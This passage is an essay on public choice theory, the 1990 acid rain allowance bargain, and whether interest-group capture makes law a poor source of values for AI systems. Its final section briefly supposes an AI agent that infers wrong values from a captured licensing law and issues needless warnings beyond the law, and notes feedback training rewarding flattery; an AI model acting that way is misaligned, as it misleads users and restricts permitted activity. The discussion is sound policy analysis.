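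In *Pathologies revisited*, Green and Shapiro (1995) replied to the symposium and stood by their verdict. Their case is strongest when they ask for findings that were not already common knowledge and that survived a test against a serious alternative. They are less convincing when they suggest that the field's faults come from the ambition to build a universal theory, because a researcher with a modest theory of one legislature can also pick favourable cases and patch the theory afterwards.

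### Can only a better theory defeat a theory?

Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, admitted that there was "a kernel of truth" in the complaint, since theory had run well ahead of testing. But he argued that Green and Shapiro had mistaken a research tradition for a single theory. Models in the tradition share only a "thin" idea of rationality, that people pursue their goals consistently and efficiently, and each must add its own assumptions about goals, information and attitudes to risk. Two models with different assumptions may make opposite predictions, and if one fails, the researcher should revise its assumptions and keep the thin idea. He also pointed out that Arrow's theorem concerns which democratic ideals are compatible with one another and was never an explanation of behaviour.

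Johnson thought that critics should have to offer a rival theory. Green and Shapiro had suggested in their book that rational self-interest explains part of what happens in every area of politics, without saying what explains the rest. Johnson replied that nobody can say where one explanation stops applying without a theory of where others take over. His example was a study by Green and Jonathan Cowden of white Americans' opposition to court-ordered busing. Self-interest had little effect on people's opinions about busing but did predict who joined protests against it. Cowden and Green inferred that people think differently when forming opinions than when deciding whether to act. Johnson thought this explained little.

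Johnson suggests that voicing an opinion in a survey takes almost no effort, may impress friends and family, and may express a fear that the government will interfere in the respondent's life next. His explanation is plausible, but it illustrates Green and Shapiro's complaint, because he could have explained the opposite result just as plausibly. The finding is useful to public choice whatever explains it. If people form opinions for many reasons but mostly act when they have something at stake, organised groups will over-represent those with a stake, as the group claim predicts.

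Johnson's defence gives capture theory little protection. It protects the thin idea of rationality, that people pursue their goals rationally, which is compatible with a senator whose goal is clean rivers. Capture theory adds that officials want money, votes or future jobs, and on Johnson's account, evidence can overturn such additions. His demand for a rival explanation is also easier to meet here than in the study of turnout, because public-interest theory, legislators' ideology and status quo bias all offer other explanations of the same laws.

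Even a correct prediction may leave the motive uncertain. *Explaining Self-Interested Behavior of Public-Spirited Policy Makers* states in its abstract that public choice has predicted government decisions fairly well, which is puzzling because experiments show that officials do not simply maximise their own advantage. It proposes that psychological processes lead well-meaning people to act in self-interested ways. A patent examiner could therefore favour a likely employer while sincerely believing that its applications were better.

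### A theory revised after failure

Mark Kelman, a law professor, complained in 1988 that public choice lacked evidence. Ginsburg thinks Kelman was partly right but treated an unfinished research programme as a finished theory. Ginsburg follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos in arguing that contrary facts alone do not defeat a theory, and that it falls only when a better one explains more. As a rough guide, he suggests comparing how much each theory explains with how complicated it is.

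His main example is collective action. In a typical experiment, four players get ten tokens each and can keep them or put them in a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player gets back only half a token for each one contributed, so a selfish player gives nothing. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 20 tokens, but if one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends with 25. Real players usually start by giving some of their tokens but not all. In repeated games giving tends to decline, and more than 70 per cent of players contribute nothing in the last round. Letting players talk face to face raises contributions, even though nobody can enforce a promise.

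Elinor Ostrom and others therefore proposed that some people are selfish, some cooperate as long as others do, and some will pay to punish those who don't. They made this revision after the fact, and a theorist could fit any result by adding enough types of people. But the revision also implies that cooperation should last longer among people who are all inclined to cooperate. Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni grouped players by how much they had given earlier and reported in 2005 that the more cooperative groups sustained much higher contributions. Passing a new test of this kind answers Green and Shapiro's objection to such a revision.

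Ginsburg describes the revised theory as faithful to the core of public choice, because it still starts from individuals making the best of their situation. That is fair, but the assumption of self-interest made the original theory cynical, and he accepts that experiments have refuted that assumption as a general description of people. Under the revised theory, small groups still have an advantage, but so do groups whose members trust each other, and a large group with enough trust can organise too.

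### Can a cynical theory make politics worse?

Steven Kelman argued in 1987 that public choice could help bring about the behaviour it describes. If citizens expect legislators to sell their votes, they may stop rewarding those who do not, and public-spirited people may stay out of politics. An essay in The American Prospect (1994) accused public choice writers of reading their own cynicism into Congress. *The Learned Helplessness of the Rational Voter* (2011) argues similarly that the rational voter model of turnout reinforces itself by displacing other ways of thinking about what a vote is for. Schwartz (2012), in *Crowding Out Morality*, applies the idea to the ideology of self-interest in general.

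None of this would show that the theory is false, but it would make the theory harder to test, because a cynical prediction might come true partly through the influence of the people who made it. Ginsburg points out that the effect can be tested by experiment. In one experiment he cites, André Blais and Robert Young gave some university students a ten-minute talk on the rational model of voting during the 1993 Canadian election campaign. Those students were less likely to vote, apparently because the talk had weakened their sense of duty. The result supports Kelman. It also suggests that D can be a real influence on behaviour rather than just a name for whatever makes people vote.

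The evidence that economics makes people selfish is weaker. Early laboratory experiments found that economics students contributed less to common pools than others. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier later studied the University of Zurich, where students can donate anonymously to two social funds when they pay their fees. Business students gave less than others, but Frey and Meier attributed the gap to who chooses the subject rather than to the teaching.

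Cynicism may also do some good. Citizens who expect capture have a reason to watch for it, and Ginsburg cites the argument that consumer and environmental movements recruited people partly by describing the imbalance Olson had identified. He also defends assuming self-interest when designing institutions, as James Madison did, even if many people are better than that. But a new penalty can lead people who were cooperating willingly to conclude that others are not, and some of them may stop. Safeguards against capture could have this effect on honest officials, though that is more a reason to design them carefully than to do without them.

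### Experiments and natural experiments since 1994

Green turned to experiments. In 2006 he, Alan Gerber and Christopher Larimer sent letters to a random sample of Michigan households before a primary election. Turnout was 29.7 per cent among people who received no letter. A letter urging people to do their civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, while one that listed the voting records of the household and its neighbours, and promised an update after the election, raised it by 8.1 points. D therefore seems to include a good deal of concern for what the neighbours think. Some economists would call that concern self-interest, but the experiment measured its effect on turnout, so the concern did not have to be inferred from the decision to vote.

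Natural experiments have also made the study of money and legislation more rigorous. In the close-election studies by Lee and colleagues and by Fowler and colleagues, the researchers could not simply choose cases that suited them. Both studies found evidence against a simple version of the theory, while the work on patent examiners supported a version of capture. These mixed results are good evidence that at least some of the claims can be refuted.

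These methods deal better with selective evidence than with flexible theory. A defender of the legislator claim can still respond to a null result by saying that the influence works through committee amendments or through threats that nobody has to carry out. Natural experiments also create a new selection problem, because researchers can study only the questions for which chance provides a comparison. Close elections are common, for example, but Congress has never assigned sugar quotas to growers at random. Researchers can reduce the room for later adjustment by publishing their prediction, and the result that would refute it, before looking at the data.

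## Bargaining among interests: the acid rain program of 1990

In 1990 Congress gave power companies millions of identical permits to pollute, under rules that anyone can recalculate. Researchers can therefore count each favour in the law, which is almost as useful to them as if Congress had assigned sugar quotas at random, something it has never done.

The permits also make it possible to examine pluralism, the view that bargaining among many competing groups is a legitimate way for a democracy to make law. Pluralists accept that groups fight over a statute and each gain something from it, so their objection to one would have to be that some of the people affected could not take part in the bargaining.

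### How the permits worked

Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and can fall as rain hundreds of miles away. In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from nearly all fossil-fuelled power plants at about 9 million tons a year from 2000, roughly half their 1980 level. A first phase, from 1995, covered only the 263 dirtiest generating units. The government issues "allowances", each of which permits one ton of emissions. Plants can sell spare allowances or save them for later, and they pay a fine of $2,000 for each ton they emit above their allowances.

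Suppose one plant can cut its emissions by a ton for $100 and another for $500. If the first plant receives a free allowance, it will cut a ton and sell the allowance to the second. If the second plant receives the allowance, it will use it, and the first will still make the cut. Total pollution and total cost are the same either way, and the allocation changes only how much money each plant ends up with. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, point out that Congress could therefore distribute allowances to win political support without endangering the program's environmental aim or raising its cost.

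Congress gave nearly all the allowances away. Selling them would have raised money for the Treasury, but utilities and their customers' representatives would have fought it. At the time, states set electricity prices according to utilities' costs, so people assumed that customers would get most of the benefit of free allowances.

### Concessions to coal states and utilities

Earlier law had favoured states that mined and burned high-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas, even if they burned low-sulphur western coal, and this removed much of western coal's advantage. During the 1980s Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who led the Senate Democrats, blocked bills on acid rain. So did John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House energy committee and feared stricter rules for cars.

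By 1990 George Mitchell of Maine, a strong supporter of acid rain controls, had replaced Byrd as leader. President George H. W. Bush had promised to be an environmental president, and his staff had taken up a trading proposal from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Senators and officials worked out the details in private sessions that any senator could attend. The Senate passed the amendments 89 to 11, and the House passed them 401 to 21.

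The coal states got some compensation. Congress set aside 3.5 million allowances for plants that installed scrubbers instead of switching to cleaner coal, and in the first phase it gave an extra 200,000 a year to plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio. For the second phase it wrote about 30 provisions, some of which applied to very few recipients. The table lists four that Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identified.

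| Description in the law | Who qualified |
|---|---|
| A state whose population grew by more than 25 per cent from 1980 to 1988, with over 30 million kilowatts of generating capacity | Florida |
| Large, dirty plants burning lignite (a low-grade coal) in a state where no area violated federal air standards | North Dakota |
| Small, dirty plants opened before 1966, whose owner had fewer than 78,000 customers and a certain amount of capacity | The city of Springfield, Missouri |
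| A utility selling electricity, steam and gas to a city and one neighbouring county, or a state authority serving the same area | Consolidated Edison and New York's state power authority |

Senator Quentin Burdick of North Dakota chaired the committee responsible for the bill, which explains the clause on lignite. Springfield's clause is harder to explain, because the city's representative was in his first term and did not sit on the House energy committee.

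To protect the cap, the negotiators agreed to scale down nearly everyone's allowances if the special provisions pushed the total too high. This made the bargaining a contest over a fixed total, but each favour took little from any one utility. North Dakota gained about 27,000 allowances a year, or 0.3 per cent of the total. A utility with 100,000 allowances would lose about 300 to North Dakota, hardly enough to justify fighting a committee chairman. But the small losses added up, and in 1992 the government had to reduce second-phase allowances by about 9.6 per cent, when most of the negotiators had expected less than 5 per cent.

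### Who gained and who lost

Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, compared the second-phase allocation with several more neutral ones. (Schmalensee had helped to prepare the administration's proposal and negotiate it with senators, so he knew the bargaining at first hand but was also judging something he had worked on.) Their simplest benchmark for existing plants was

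allowances = past fuel use × the lower of (past emission rate, 1.2) / 2,000,

where fuel use is in millions of British thermal units, a measure of heat, and the emission rate is in pounds of sulphur dioxide per million units. Dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons. Suppose two plants each burned 20 million of these units a year. A dirty one with a rate of 4 emitted 40,000 tons and would get 12,000 allowances. A clean one with a rate of 0.5 emitted 5,000 tons and would get 5,000. Joskow and Schmalensee then scaled the results to match the total in the law.

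A second benchmark added the law's basic distinctions between fuels and between old and new plants. A third was the allocation that would have cost least if states could not trade with one another. The table compares the actual allocation with the average of the three benchmarks for some of the biggest winners and losers.

| State | Allowances gained or lost per year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| California | +61,727 | +202% |
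| New York | +58,992 | +28% |
| Illinois | +57,126 | +15% |
| North Dakota | +27,168 | +21% |
| Kentucky | −31,359 | −8% |
| Tennessee | −50,057 | −16% |
| Pennsylvania | −88,052 | −14% |
| West Virginia | −93,666 | −18% |

The states with high-sulphur coal failed to stop the law and also received fewer allowances than a plain formula would have given them. The winners were mostly cleaner states, which were more numerous but had less at stake per person. Simple interest-group theory would have predicted nearly the opposite, because the high-sulphur states had the most to lose, their industries were well organised, and several of their legislators held powerful posts.

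Defenders of interest-group theory can reply, with partial support from the figures, that the coal states were compensated in another form. West Virginia's plants received an average of about 96,000 scrubber allowances a year for five years, or 480,000 in all. In the second phase, the state lost about 94,000 allowances a year for ten years, or 940,000. The scrubber allowances therefore made up for about half of the loss, or somewhat more if earlier allowances are worth more than later ones. West Virginia still did not gain overall, and utilities had to pay for scrubbers to get the allowances.

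Joskow and Schmalensee also tried to predict the states' gains and losses statistically. Dirtier states did worse. States did better if they were large and closely contested in elections, or if their members led the House energy committee or its subcommittees. But ordinary committee seats and Senate posts made no detectable difference. Models with one measure of dirtiness and one of political importance explained only 18 to 40 per cent of the variation. They concluded that no simple theory fitted the data well. Their measures of political importance overlapped too much to show which mattered.

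Congress never held a recorded vote on the allocation, so the evidence comes from simulated votes, which assume that legislators would choose whichever option gave their state more allowances. Cutting every state's emissions by the same percentage would have lost to the simple formula by 70 to 24 in the Senate and 303 to 126 in the House. The actual allocation would have beaten the simple formula by 50 to 44 in the Senate but lost by 220 to 209 in the House. If legislators ignored changes of less than 5 per cent, the actual allocation would have won comfortably in both chambers. This suggests that the negotiators had to satisfy a majority as well as a few powerful members.

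### The favours beside the benefits

The 14 most favoured states gained about 383,000 allowances a year, or 4 per cent of the total. A comparison by type of plant, using only the simplest benchmark, shows a shift of about 775,000, or 8 per cent. In 1990 people expected all the allowances together to be worth $5 billion a year, which would make these shifts worth roughly $210 million and $420 million. Some of the shifts had technical justifications, so not all of this money was a favour. But the state totals do not show favours to single utilities, such as a clause that helped Detroit Edison even though Michigan as a whole lost allowances.

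Estimates of the benefits vary widely, but even the lowest is more than a hundred times the larger shift in allowances. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimated benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion a year and costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. An official assessment, the *National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program Report to Congress 2011* (2011), which also covers the law's limits on nitrogen oxides, put the health benefits at $170 billion to $430 billion in 2010 and the cost at about $3 billion a year.

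About a third of the early reductions in emissions resulted not from the program but from railway deregulation, which made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. The size of the benefits is also weak evidence that the bargaining worked well. More than 95 per cent of them come from reducing fine particles that damage people's health, and the evidence of that damage built up mostly after 1990. Some studies at the time estimated that the benefits would roughly equal the costs. The negotiators were trying to save lakes and forests, which have recovered slowly.

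Congress wrote rules that counted tons of pollution regardless of how many people breathed it. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits* (Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2017) estimated that health damage in 2002 was $2.4 billion higher than if each plant had kept to its own allowances, because western plants sold allowances to plants in the more crowded East. But the paper also found that the trading program saved $200 million in costs and $170 million in health damage that year compared with a uniform limit on emission rates with the same total emissions.

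### Groups that restrain one another

The coal states' defeat would not have surprised the classic pluralists. David Truman argued in *The Governmental Process* (1951) that most people belong to several groups (a coal miner may also be an angler), so a group that pushes too hard divides its own members. He added that people with a shared but unorganised interest may organise if someone threatens it, and that politicians anticipate this. Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, found that different people influenced decisions on redevelopment, schools and party nominations. Elections do not record how strongly people care about an issue, but Dahl had thought in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) that people who care more tend to take a more active part, so bargaining gives their views extra weight.

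The environmental movement of the 1980s behaved much as Truman would have expected. The Sierra Club's membership grew more than sixfold during the decade, partly in reaction to President Reagan's opposition to environmental rules. But Olson objected that many large groups never form, whatever the threat. The bargain of 1990 avoided much of this problem because the main parties were states. Clean states did not have to recruit members or collect dues, since each already had two senators. By contrast, people who buy sugar or need a licensed dentist are spread across every state, so no senator represents them in particular.

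The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made a different objection in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He wrote that in the pluralist heaven "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent", and he guessed that about 90 per cent of people could not get into the pressure system. If he was right, the results of bargaining depend on how much people can afford to spend as well as how much they care. Gilens and Page's finding that policy follows affluent opinion more closely than average opinion is consistent with his view.

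The treatment of coal workers in 1990 gives Schattschneider some support. Byrd proposed generous aid for miners who lost their jobs, but the Senate rejected it by one vote. Congress instead authorised a smaller program of $250 million for all displaced workers, and the government had spent less than $29 million of it by May 1995. The scrubber allowances, worth $700 million at $200 each, went to utilities, though they indirectly helped to protect some miners' jobs.

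Theodore Lowi, in *The End of Liberalism* (1969), complained that Congress passed vague laws and left the real decisions to agencies and the groups they dealt with, which let private groups exercise public power. This objection applies better to licensing boards than to the acid rain program, where Congress wrote the allocation rules itself. Lowi's remedy was clearer statutes, but the precise wording of the clause about 78,000 customers made it harder for the public to see that it was written for one city.

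### Becker's argument about waste

Pluralists said little about which groups to expect to win. In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, Becker (1983) offered an answer based on deadweight loss. A more wasteful subsidy gives the payers more reason to resist it and the recipients less reason to fight for it.

In a simplified version, a policy is meant to transfer an amount T. Waste reduces the recipients' gain to T(1 − s) and raises the payers' loss to T(1 + t). Let k be the amount of pressure that recipients produce for each dollar they have at stake, compared with the payers. The transfer survives if

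k(1 − s) > 1 + t.

Suppose a policy transfers $100 million. If recipients keep $90 million and payers lose $120 million, the recipients must be at least 1.33 times as politically effective as the payers. If more is wasted, and recipients keep $80 million while payers lose $150 million, they must be nearly 1.9 times as effective. Waste also tends to grow faster than the transfer, which limits how large a subsidy can become. A law that corrects a market failure has an advantage because the winners gain more than the losers lose. Becker could therefore use one model to explain both useful regulation and favours to the powerful.

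The choice of permit trading fits this argument, since it promised to cut pollution for less money than older methods. The poor showing of equal percentage cuts in the simulated votes also fits, because without trading between states those cuts would have cost about 30 per cent more than the cheapest allocation, while the alternatives would have cost 5 to 10 per cent more. The treatment of scrubbers fits badly. Paying miners directly would probably have wasted less than paying utilities to install scrubbers when cleaner coal was often cheaper, but the proposal for direct payments failed and the scrubber allowances passed. The 1990 law was also supposed to repeal the scrubber rule of 1977, but the government had still not issued a replacement by January 1998.

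Becker's model allows for such cases through k, which depends partly on how well each group stops its members from free riding. *Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (2008), which applies the model to farm policy, separates this from how much a policy wastes. The distinction is useful because payers who never organise resist little however much they lose, as with sugar. If researchers infer k only from who won, the model will fit any result. Its more testable prediction is that a given group will tend to get its money in the least wasteful way available.

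The prediction implies that more efficient taxes can lead to larger government, which is awkward for people who want smaller government. Becker and Mulligan, in *Accounting for the Growth of Government*, list such taxes among the possible reasons why governments grew in the twentieth century. If a tax does less damage, taxpayers resist it less, and recipients can get more. Tradable allowances may have had a similar effect in 1990, because they let negotiators hand out favours without endangering the cap.

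### Is political competition as efficient as a market?

Donald Wittman went further than Becker in a 1989 article and in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995). He argued that theories of government failure assume extremely foolish voters, little competition among politicians or very costly bargaining, and that economists would reject such assumptions about a market. A party that wastes public money gives its rivals something to campaign on, much as an overpriced shop invites a competitor. Voters do not need to study every bill if they can judge parties by reputation.

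Airline deregulation is the kind of correction Wittman would expect, but it took 40 years. One reason such corrections can be slow is that, as Stigler pointed out, an election covers hundreds of issues at once. A promise to repeal the scrubber rule would therefore have won a party few votes. Wittman could answer that any program that survives must have benefits its critics have missed. This is sometimes true, as the health effects of sulphur dioxide show, but as a general answer it is as unhelpful as the claim that every surviving law is an old victory for business.

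The law professors Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey took a middle position in *Law and Public Choice* (1991), reading the evidence as showing that organised interests, constituents and legislators' own beliefs all affect what Congress does. They therefore opposed proposals for judges to strike down economic laws more readily on the ground that interest groups had obtained them. A middle position could fit any outcome unless it predicts where each influence will be strongest. In 1990 the division was fairly clear, as the coal interests lost on the public question of whether to cut emissions and individual utilities did best in the obscure clauses.

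### When a bargain gives a law authority

A bargain gives people a reason to respect a law if the people it burdens had a representative in the negotiations who could refuse or ask for something in return. The central deal of 1990 nearly meets this condition. Every state with a stake could send its senators to the negotiations. The states that lost had been able to block action for a decade, and they obtained partial compensation. They could also propose a different allocation on the Senate floor.

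Springfield's clause is harder to justify. Other utilities gave up allowances for it because each lost too little to notice, which is not the same as consenting. The clause may still have been fair, since small old plants were expensive to clean up. A reasonable test is whether Congress would have passed it if the text had named the city and given the reason. If not, the clause is evidence only that somebody had access to the people drafting the bill.

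The outcome of even a fair negotiation depends on the rights each side has when it begins. Utilities had been free to emit sulphur dioxide from most of their old plants, so the negotiators treated past fuel use as the natural basis for allocating allowances. People who lived downwind received none. If the law had already given them a right to clean air, the utilities would have had to buy their permission to pollute, and the same senators might have sent the $5 billion a year to them instead.

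## Whether interest-group influence disqualifies law as a source of values for AI

Whether interest-group influence makes law unfit to guide AI depends largely on whether designers want their systems to obey statutes or to learn values from them. The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments, for example, give extra pollution allowances to certain utilities with fewer than 78,000 customers, but don't explain why those utilities deserved them. An AI system trained on the Act could obey this clause without drawing any conclusion from it. It could also mistakenly conclude that Americans wanted small utilities to pollute more.

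### Proposals for AI guided by law

Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, treats public law as a constantly updated record of which actions a society approves of in which circumstances, and considers it the most legitimate source of societal values that a computer can learn from. He argues that the alternatives (surveys, people who label situations as ethical or unethical, and developers' beliefs) lack an authoritative way to combine many people's preferences. Anyone combining preferences must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to add them up, whereas legislatures already have accepted answers. Nay concedes that law partly reflects political power and imperfectly sums citizens' preferences. In an online essay on the same idea, he listed reducing regulatory capture among the tasks that would support it.

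*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats law as a lower bound on the conduct of AI systems, so that obeying it is necessary but not sufficient for acting well. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors, 2025) argues for designing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, to obey human laws. O'Keefe had earlier sketched a procedure for this, in which the agent refuses to do anything clearly illegal. If an action may be illegal, the agent asks a human or AI counsellor for an opinion and weighs the likely legal consequences against the benefit to its user. It does everything else it is asked to do. The agent can follow this procedure without thinking that the laws are good.

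Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, wants law to guide AI systems as well as judge their conduct. He suggests that an AI system could learn from public spending that society generally values childhood education more than adult education, and local sports teams more than graffiti collectives. The sports example is weak because spending on teams may reflect their owners' influence rather than public values. Team owners are few, rich and well organised, and economists have long criticised stadium subsidies as a poor deal for taxpayers. A system that read farm law the same way would conclude that Americans care more about sugar beet than about lettuce, because sugar beet gets more government support.

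### The objection and the three uses of law

The sceptic's argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems should take their values from the public as a whole, not from groups that have organised to obtain favours.
2. Organised groups obtained some statutes against the interests of most people.
3. The text of a statute seldom shows whether this happened.
4. An AI system that takes its values from statutes will therefore adopt some of these groups' aims without anyone noticing.
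5. Law is therefore unfit to be a source of values for AI.

To conclude that interest-group influence disqualifies law, the sceptic must also show either that these errors are so common that the rest of the law is worthless as a guide, or that another source has fewer of them. The strong thesis, that organised interests decide most law, would establish the first. If only the weak thesis is true, the sceptic has to find a better source. The argument also assumes that the AI system takes its values from law, which is only one of three ways to use it.

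| Use of law | What the system takes from a statute | Effect of a captured statute |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying it as a constraint | A limit on what it may do | It upholds the favour but need not approve of it |
| Inferring values from its content | Evidence of what society cares about | It mistakes a group's aim for the public's and may apply it elsewhere |
| Borrowing its methods of reasoning | Ways to interpret instructions and settle conflicts | Little direct effect |

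Legal methods are the least exposed to interest-group influence because the same rule of interpretation helps different people in different cases. Under one old rule, courts read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and an AI developer could apply the same rule to its own instructions. But legal methods are not completely safe. Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that companies that often go to court can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight the ones likely to set a helpful precedent.

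The damage to inferred values depends on how a legislature treats proposals that the public would reject. Let a be the chance that it adopts a restriction that an informed public would want, and b the chance that it adopts one that an informed public would not want. Finding the restriction in the statute book then changes the odds that the public wants it:

odds after = odds before × a / b.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds are even that the public wants a restriction. If a statute imposing it has an 80 per cent chance of passing when the public wants it and a 10 per cent chance when the public doesn't, its passage raises those odds to 8 to 1. If a well-organised trade is lobbying for the restriction, the chances might be 90 and 60 per cent, and passage would raise the odds only to 1.5 to 1. A law against theft is good evidence of what people value because no small group makes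 money from it, so it would be unlikely to pass if the public didn't want it. A sugar quota is poor evidence because Congress would probably have adopted it whatever shoppers wanted.

Agreement among many legislatures is weaker evidence of public demand when the same interest group had reason to lobby each of them. If ten states decided independently, and each was 1.5 times as likely to pass a law when the public wanted it, their agreement would raise even odds of public demand to about 58 to 1. But every state licenses barbers, whose work is neither very risky nor very complex, and barbers everywhere had the same reason to ask for licensing. An AI system that counted each state's law as separate evidence would assign a very high probability to a public demand that may never have existed.

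A well-informed AI system could correct for interest-group influence by learning from economists as well as from statutes, and by trusting a provision less if a small industry gains from it and Congress never voted on it separately. This would work better than reading statutes naively, but the judgment about which laws to trust would come from outside the law, and the company that trained the system would have a large say in it.

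Capture also keeps rules from becoming law. Before 1990 the legal limits on sulphur dioxide from old power plants were often lax, so an AI system running such a plant could have obeyed every law and still damaged the lungs of people downwind. If law is the lower bound on an AI system's conduct, that bound is too low wherever an industry has blocked a rule. Kolt and colleagues accept that law does not address many important questions and want other methods to go beyond it. But a system that inferred its values from law might treat whatever the law does not prohibit as acceptable.

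### Advice for an unlicensed hair braider

Suppose a woman who has braided hair for years asks an AI agent to help her start a braiding business by building a website, taking bookings and collecting payments. Her state requires a licence that takes 500 hours of training, as Louisiana did, and she doesn't have one.

An agent that treats the law as a constraint would tell her she needs a licence and refuse to take paid bookings until she had one. It could still find her the cheapest approved course, check for exemptions, compare the rules in neighbouring states and draft a letter to her state legislator. It could tell her about the braider in Utah who won in federal court. If she asked whether braiding was dangerous, it would look at the evidence and say that basic hygiene matters but 500 hours of training is hard to justify.

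An agent that inferred values from the statute would reason that a state would not demand 500 hours of training for harmless work, and conclude that society considers hair braiding dangerous. It could then apply this mistaken conclusion to questions the licensing law does not cover. For example, it might warn a customer not to let a friend braid her hair for free, or advise a landlord to charge a braider more for insurance. A legislature can repeal a licensing rule, but it would have no control over what the agent had learned from it.

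Legal methods would help if the rule were unclear. If the statute regulated "cosmetology" without mentioning braiding, the agent could ask, as a court might, what the legislature had wanted to prevent. If the aim was to prevent chemical burns, the law might not cover braiding. O'Keefe's procedure would then have the agent consult a counsellor, since the braider could be fined if the agent misread the law.

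Even AI agents that merely obey a captured rule could make it more harmful. Kolt and colleagues note that legislators write most laws expecting only partial enforcement. Some hair braiders in Louisiana must have worked without a licence. If the AI agents behind every website and payment service refused to help them, the rule would exclude more people than it did when only inspectors enforced it.

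Boeglin would reduce this problem by making AI systems "rule-guided" instead of "rule-governed", terms he takes from the computer scientist Henry Prakken. Rule-guided systems would concentrate on laws that carry serious penalties and that officials regularly enforce. This is practical because nobody can comply with all the hundreds of thousands of American laws and regulations. But interest groups can capture enforcement too. A licensing board made up of practitioners has a strong incentive to pursue competitors who charge less, while an agency that favours its industry may leave its rules unenforced. An AI system that followed the pattern of enforcement would apply the licensing rules strictly to the braider but give little weight to the rules the agency leaves unenforced.

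### Two replies from Boeglin

Boeglin considers the objection that law is flawed and unrepresentative. He replies that the remedy would be to reform the law for everyone, and that its flaws do not justify giving AI systems different rules from the ones people live by.

The reply is persuasive about obedience. If a developer let its agents ignore licensing rules that it considered captured, it would in effect repeal a state law for its own customers, while a braider without an agent would still have to comply. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that systems which choose the laws they follow could undermine the equal application of law. They say a well-designed system should still refuse to follow laws that support atrocities such as slavery or genocide, and they suggest international human rights as a possible standard for less obvious cases. Few of the laws that interest groups obtain would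 violate that standard. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects free choice of employment, which might help the braider, but no human right forbids a sugar quota.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of inferring values from law. People pay the higher price of sugar without believing that growers deserve the money, and they can campaign against a law while obeying it. Treating AI systems like people would therefore mean letting them obey laws they do not endorse. Reform is also slow, as the sugar program shows, and a system trained today would learn from the law as it is. If people then asked it what the public wanted, it might answer with the existing law, which would slow reform further.

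Boeglin's other reply is that law "might be the best we've got," because every alternative has a weaker claim to legitimacy. He admits that the American system has a gerrymandered Congress, presidents who lose the national vote and an unelected Supreme Court. But he thinks these faults are small compared with those of the alternatives, such as having AI follow the tenets of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with limited resources.

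He is probably right that no philosophical movement has a comparable right to make rules for everyone. But legitimacy is a better reason to obey a law than to agree with it. A court's judgment binds the losing side without showing that the losing side was wrong, and an election gives the winner power without proving that the winner's policies are what voters value. Even if law is the best single source of values, it doesn't follow that a designer should rely on it alone.

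In an online discussion of Nay's essay, a critic objected that the case for law's legitimacy describes an idealised democratic process, whereas developers can only use the law that exists. The critic thought law was useful evidence about human values but saw no reason to favour it over other evidence, such as fiction and direct observation of people. Nay answered that law was far from perfect, but that he knew of no other process that enough people would accept. The critic's point is fair, since the theory of democratic lawmaking doesn't make the sugar program any more representative. But the same standard applies to other sources of values, so existing law should be compared with company rules and public consultations as they actually work.

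### Company rules, user feedback and public deliberation

Developers already have several sources of values to choose from, and each gives private interests a different opening.

| Source | Who decides | Main opening for private interests | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | Elected legislators | Lobbying, especially over obscure clauses | Vote, sue or campaign for repeal |
| Company specifications | The developer | The developer's own commercial aims | Complain or use another product |
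| User feedback | Users and paid raters | Profit from answers that please users | Very little, unless they are users |
| Public deliberation | Selected citizens | The sponsor's choice of questions and use of the answers | Very little, unless the organisers select them |

A company specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, sets out how a developer wants its system to behave. The developer is itself an interested party, so no outside group needs to capture the document. Kolt and colleagues complain that developers often choose the principles with little public input or scrutiny. The original version of Claude's constitution, for example, drew on both the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. On the other hand, an AI company has no reason to favour sugar growers or dentists. Its specification is heavily exposed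 to one private interest, whereas statutes are exposed to thousands, many of which oppose one another.

Training on user feedback rewards a system for answers that users rate highly. No lobby could easily buy the opinions of millions of users, so this source of values is well protected against the kind of influence Olson described. But such training also rewards flattery, and Kolt and colleagues warn that companies can use it to keep people on their products for longer. It also leaves out everyone outside the conversation. For example, a factory manager may give a high rating to advice that sends the factory's smoke over the next town, whose residents have no say in the rating.

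Public deliberation looks the most promising in theory. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and vote on one another's suggestions. Because the organisers recruited the participants, large, scattered groups could be heard without first having to organise. But Anthropic still decided whether to use the results. The lack of capture so far is also weak evidence that deliberation would resist it, because industries have had no reason to lobby such panels. If a panel's answers determined which products millions of AI agents recommended, companies would soon try to influence who wrote the questions.

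Surveys and panels are not fully independent of the law either. Boeglin cites research showing that whether an action is legal affects how moral people think it is. Someone who has always lived with licensed barbers may tell a panel that barbers need licences.

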